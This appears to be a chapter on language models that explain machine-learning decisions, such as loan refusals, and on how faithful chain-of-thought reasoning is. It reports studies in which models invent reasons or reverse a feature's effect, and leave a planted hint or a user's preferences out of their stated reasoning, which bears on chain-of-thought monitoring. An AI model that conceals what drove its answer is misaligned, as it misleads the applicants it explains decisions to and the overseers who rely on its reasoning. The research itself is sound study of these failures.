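For the refused loan applicant, with the average applicant as the baseline, a good explanation would be:

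> You scored 0.20, and we approve applicants who score at least 0.50. Our average applicant scores 0.325. From that average, your debt lowered your score by 0.15 and your lack of a long credit history lowered it by 0.11. Your stable income raised it by 0.14.

A misleading one could use the same numbers:

> Your debt shows that you have trouble managing money, which makes you likely to default. Paying it off would raise your score by 0.15.

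The statements about debt would pass the check because she has a debt, it counted against her, and it had the largest effect. But the cause given in the first sentence is made up, since the credit model contains nothing about how she manages money. The second sentence presents an attribution as the effect of an action, so she would wrongly conclude that paying off the debt would not get her the loan.

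Ordinary language can also express things that a single score cannot. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that people need to know for whom and under what conditions a feature matters. A rule such as "Debt lowers the score only for applicants with a stable income" is easy to understand, but no SHAP chart of one applicant shows it. A language model that receives only her three SHAP values does not have enough information to state this rule reliably. The lender would first have to run the credit model on altered applicant files and add the results to the prompt.

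### How often the text contradicts the numbers

Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain the same 400 decisions. The table shows how often the texts were correct:

| Language model | Feature values | Direction of effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
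| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, one to five years of work experience counted in favour of employees in a Saudi dataset, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the text gave the correct direction of the most important feature for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

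Some texts contained an invented reason because none of the top three features supported the decision. In a third of the cases about Portuguese students, all three counted towards passing. This is possible because SHAP compares a student's prediction with the average prediction, while the decision depended on a fixed threshold, here a 10% predicted risk of failing. Two of the language models then described strengths as weaknesses, for example by writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

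Plausible but false explanations could be especially harmful to developers. If a language model had explained the newsgroup classifier's prediction with a sensible reason instead of the word "Posting", it would have hidden the fault that LIME revealed.

People can receive unequal explanations even when the text is accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to its explanations for 38% of rejected non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of rejected white ones. These disclaimers took up part of the explanation's 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, compared with 28.0% when it did not.

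The five models were not the newest available in late 2026, and newer ones will probably make fewer errors about direction. But a bank that wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and the small models did worst.

Another remedy is to send faulty text back for correction. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a program compared 100 explanations with their SHAP values and reported to a language model which features it had described wrongly. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty explanations fell from 30 to 3. The improvement looks larger than it would in normal use because He and Martens chose to start with the worst of four sets of explanations. The program that gave the feedback also measured the result, and it accepted vague descriptions such as "many" as correct values. More importantly, it could only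 compare the text with the SHAP values, so it could not detect whether those values were the wrong ones for the question being asked.

### Follow-up questions

A reader who does not understand a letter may have questions. TalkToModel, a system by Slack and colleagues, lets users ask about a model's predictions in conversation. Answering well can require a new calculation. If the refused applicant asks whether she would have got the loan without her debt, a system that runs the credit model again can correctly tell her she would, but one that has only her SHAP values might add 0.15 to her score and tell her she would not.

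*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for doctors that also answers questions. A random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes, LIME identifies the main features, and a language model explains the result using medical texts retrieved from a database. When a doctor asks a question, the language model receives the patient's data, the prediction and LIME's results. It can explain what a high glucose level means, but the prompt contains no information about how the prediction would change if the level were lower.

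The system also prompts the language model for its own diagnosis and reasons. It shows these reasons only if the diagnosis matches the random forest's, which happened for 82% of patients. In one example, both predicted diabetes. LIME gave glucose the largest weight, followed by body mass index and age, while the language model based its diagnosis on glucose alone. Two models can therefore agree for partly different reasons. They can also both be wrong, which was the second most common outcome. The doctor would then see two matching predictions and a list of medical references supporting the wrong diagnosis.

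*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* describes a similar system for engineers, covering power faults and the energy use of buildings. The system uses a template to pass the LIME or SHAP results to a language model, which writes five points, including possible biases. The framework's fidelity and stability scores apply to the LIME and SHAP results, so a high score does not mean the text is accurate.

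People generally like explanations in words. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier research in which both laypeople and experts preferred written stories to the SHAP values behind them and found the stories easier to understand. But a story that contains a plausible falsehood may be just as easy to understand.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Over-reliance was worse when a language model ran the conversation. Earlier, LIME's highlights had also made people more likely to accept a model's advice.

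### When a language model explains its own answer

If a language model assesses the loan application itself, there may be no table of attributions to compare with the reasons it gives. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model generates each new word from all the text so far. But it does not record the network's calculations, and it can leave out a factor that decided the answer.

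Researchers test for such omissions by planting a cue:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations in these cases mention the hint.

This applies the old method of removing one input to a prompt. The comparison shows that the hint mattered, whatever the explanation says.

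*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. When the hint was the user's opinion, models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases. An earlier study that Young cites found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

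The final answer that users read can be much less complete than the chain of thought. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. These figures are approximate because they depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the gap between the chains and the answers is much larger than that, and a refused applicant would probably receive only the final answer.

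A chain can also refer to a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and asked for advice, for example on a county's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. If the advice matched the user's politics, they checked whether the chain recorded a decision to adapt the advice to the user.

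All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when a summary stated it, and less often when the information came from a software tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this difference. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where a model already took a firm position without the cue, but some answers may still have matched the preference by chance.

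The result matters for lenders because an AI assistant that handles loan applications would get much of its information from files and emails. If an email showed that a manager disliked a certain group of applicants, the email could influence the assistant's recommendation without appearing in the reasons it gives.

Researchers can make a model mention cues more often, but this does not necessarily make its explanations more accurate. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) changed a model's internal activity to increase these mentions, but warns that the change may only draw the model's attention to the cue. A model could also mention a cue that it did not use. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured a cue's influence inside a model by directly altering the model's internal activity.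 It found no clear link between mentioning the cue and being influenced by it in 32 selected chains of thought, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chain of thought is not sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, because it often differs from the hidden calculations behind the answer even when every step is easy to follow. The paper also argues that a chain of thought is not necessary, because other methods may reveal what a model relied on without one.

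Defenders reply that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, recommends using a model's chain of thought alongside other safety methods and warns that it could become less informative if companies change how they develop models. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a perfect account of a model's calculations from one that helps people detect dangerous behaviour.

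Both sides can be right because they have different purposes. A developer who reads thousands of chains benefits from every problem they reveal, even if they miss others. An applicant gets only one explanation and needs it to be correct. If the best result in Young's test also applied to loans, about one in ten people whose application was decided by an improper hint would get an explanation that did not mention it.

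### Attributions for the words of a prompt

LIME and SHAP offer a way to check a language model's stated reasons by treating the words or sentences of the prompt as features. If removing a manager's email from the prompt changes a refusal into an approval, the email affected the decision, even if the model's explanation leaves it out.

This is simplest when the answer is a single word, because the program can measure how the probability of "approve" changes. Even then, the results can be unreliable. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) found that SHAP's scores for a small model that classified film reviews varied with the settings, while integrated gradients were more stable. But Kancharla judged this mainly by eye, and the model did not generate text.

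Longer answers require much more computation. If each of LIME's usual 5,000 altered versions of a prompt leads to a 500-word answer, the model has to write 2.5 million words to explain one response. Dividing the prompt into ten sentences reduces the number of possible versions to 1,024, but the model still has to write about half a million words, and the result cannot show which word in a sentence mattered.

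Long answers are also hard to compare. A program could score how similar each new answer is to the original, but adding "not" to a recommendation may barely change the score while reversing the meaning. It could instead score the effect of each prompt word on each answer word, but a 200-word prompt and a 500-word answer would produce 100,000 scores, far too many to read. Each word also depends on the words the model has already written, so an early change can alter everything after it. Many models choose words partly at random, so the answer may differ even if the prompt stays the same.

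*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies FeatureSHAP, a SHAP-based method, to prompts for writing and summarising code. FeatureSHAP did better than random scores and at least as well as asking a language model which parts of the prompt mattered. The median rating for faithfulness was 4 on most examples and 3 on one code-writing example. Raters found the highlights helpful for checking whether the code covered the requirements. But they could not see how the model had produced its output, so their ratings measure whether the scores looked plausible, not whether they were correct.

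### The return of MYCIN's dialogue

A doctor who questions a language model about a diagnosis is doing much what physicians did when they typed WHY and HOW into MYCIN. The language model is far easier to talk to, since it accepts any question and can adapt its answer to the reader. But MYCIN's answers came from the rules it had applied, while a language model answers HOW by generating more text, which may be no more accurate than its first explanation.

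Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, try to restore part of this link. In one of their designs, language models propose options and criteria, weight each criterion, and score each option. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the weighted scores to determine the best option. A loan officer could check the sum and see which criterion decided the result, but could not see why a language model gave an applicant three points for reliability instead of seven. MYCIN's rules also contained numbers that the program could not justify, but those numbers came from medical experts whom the team could ask about them.
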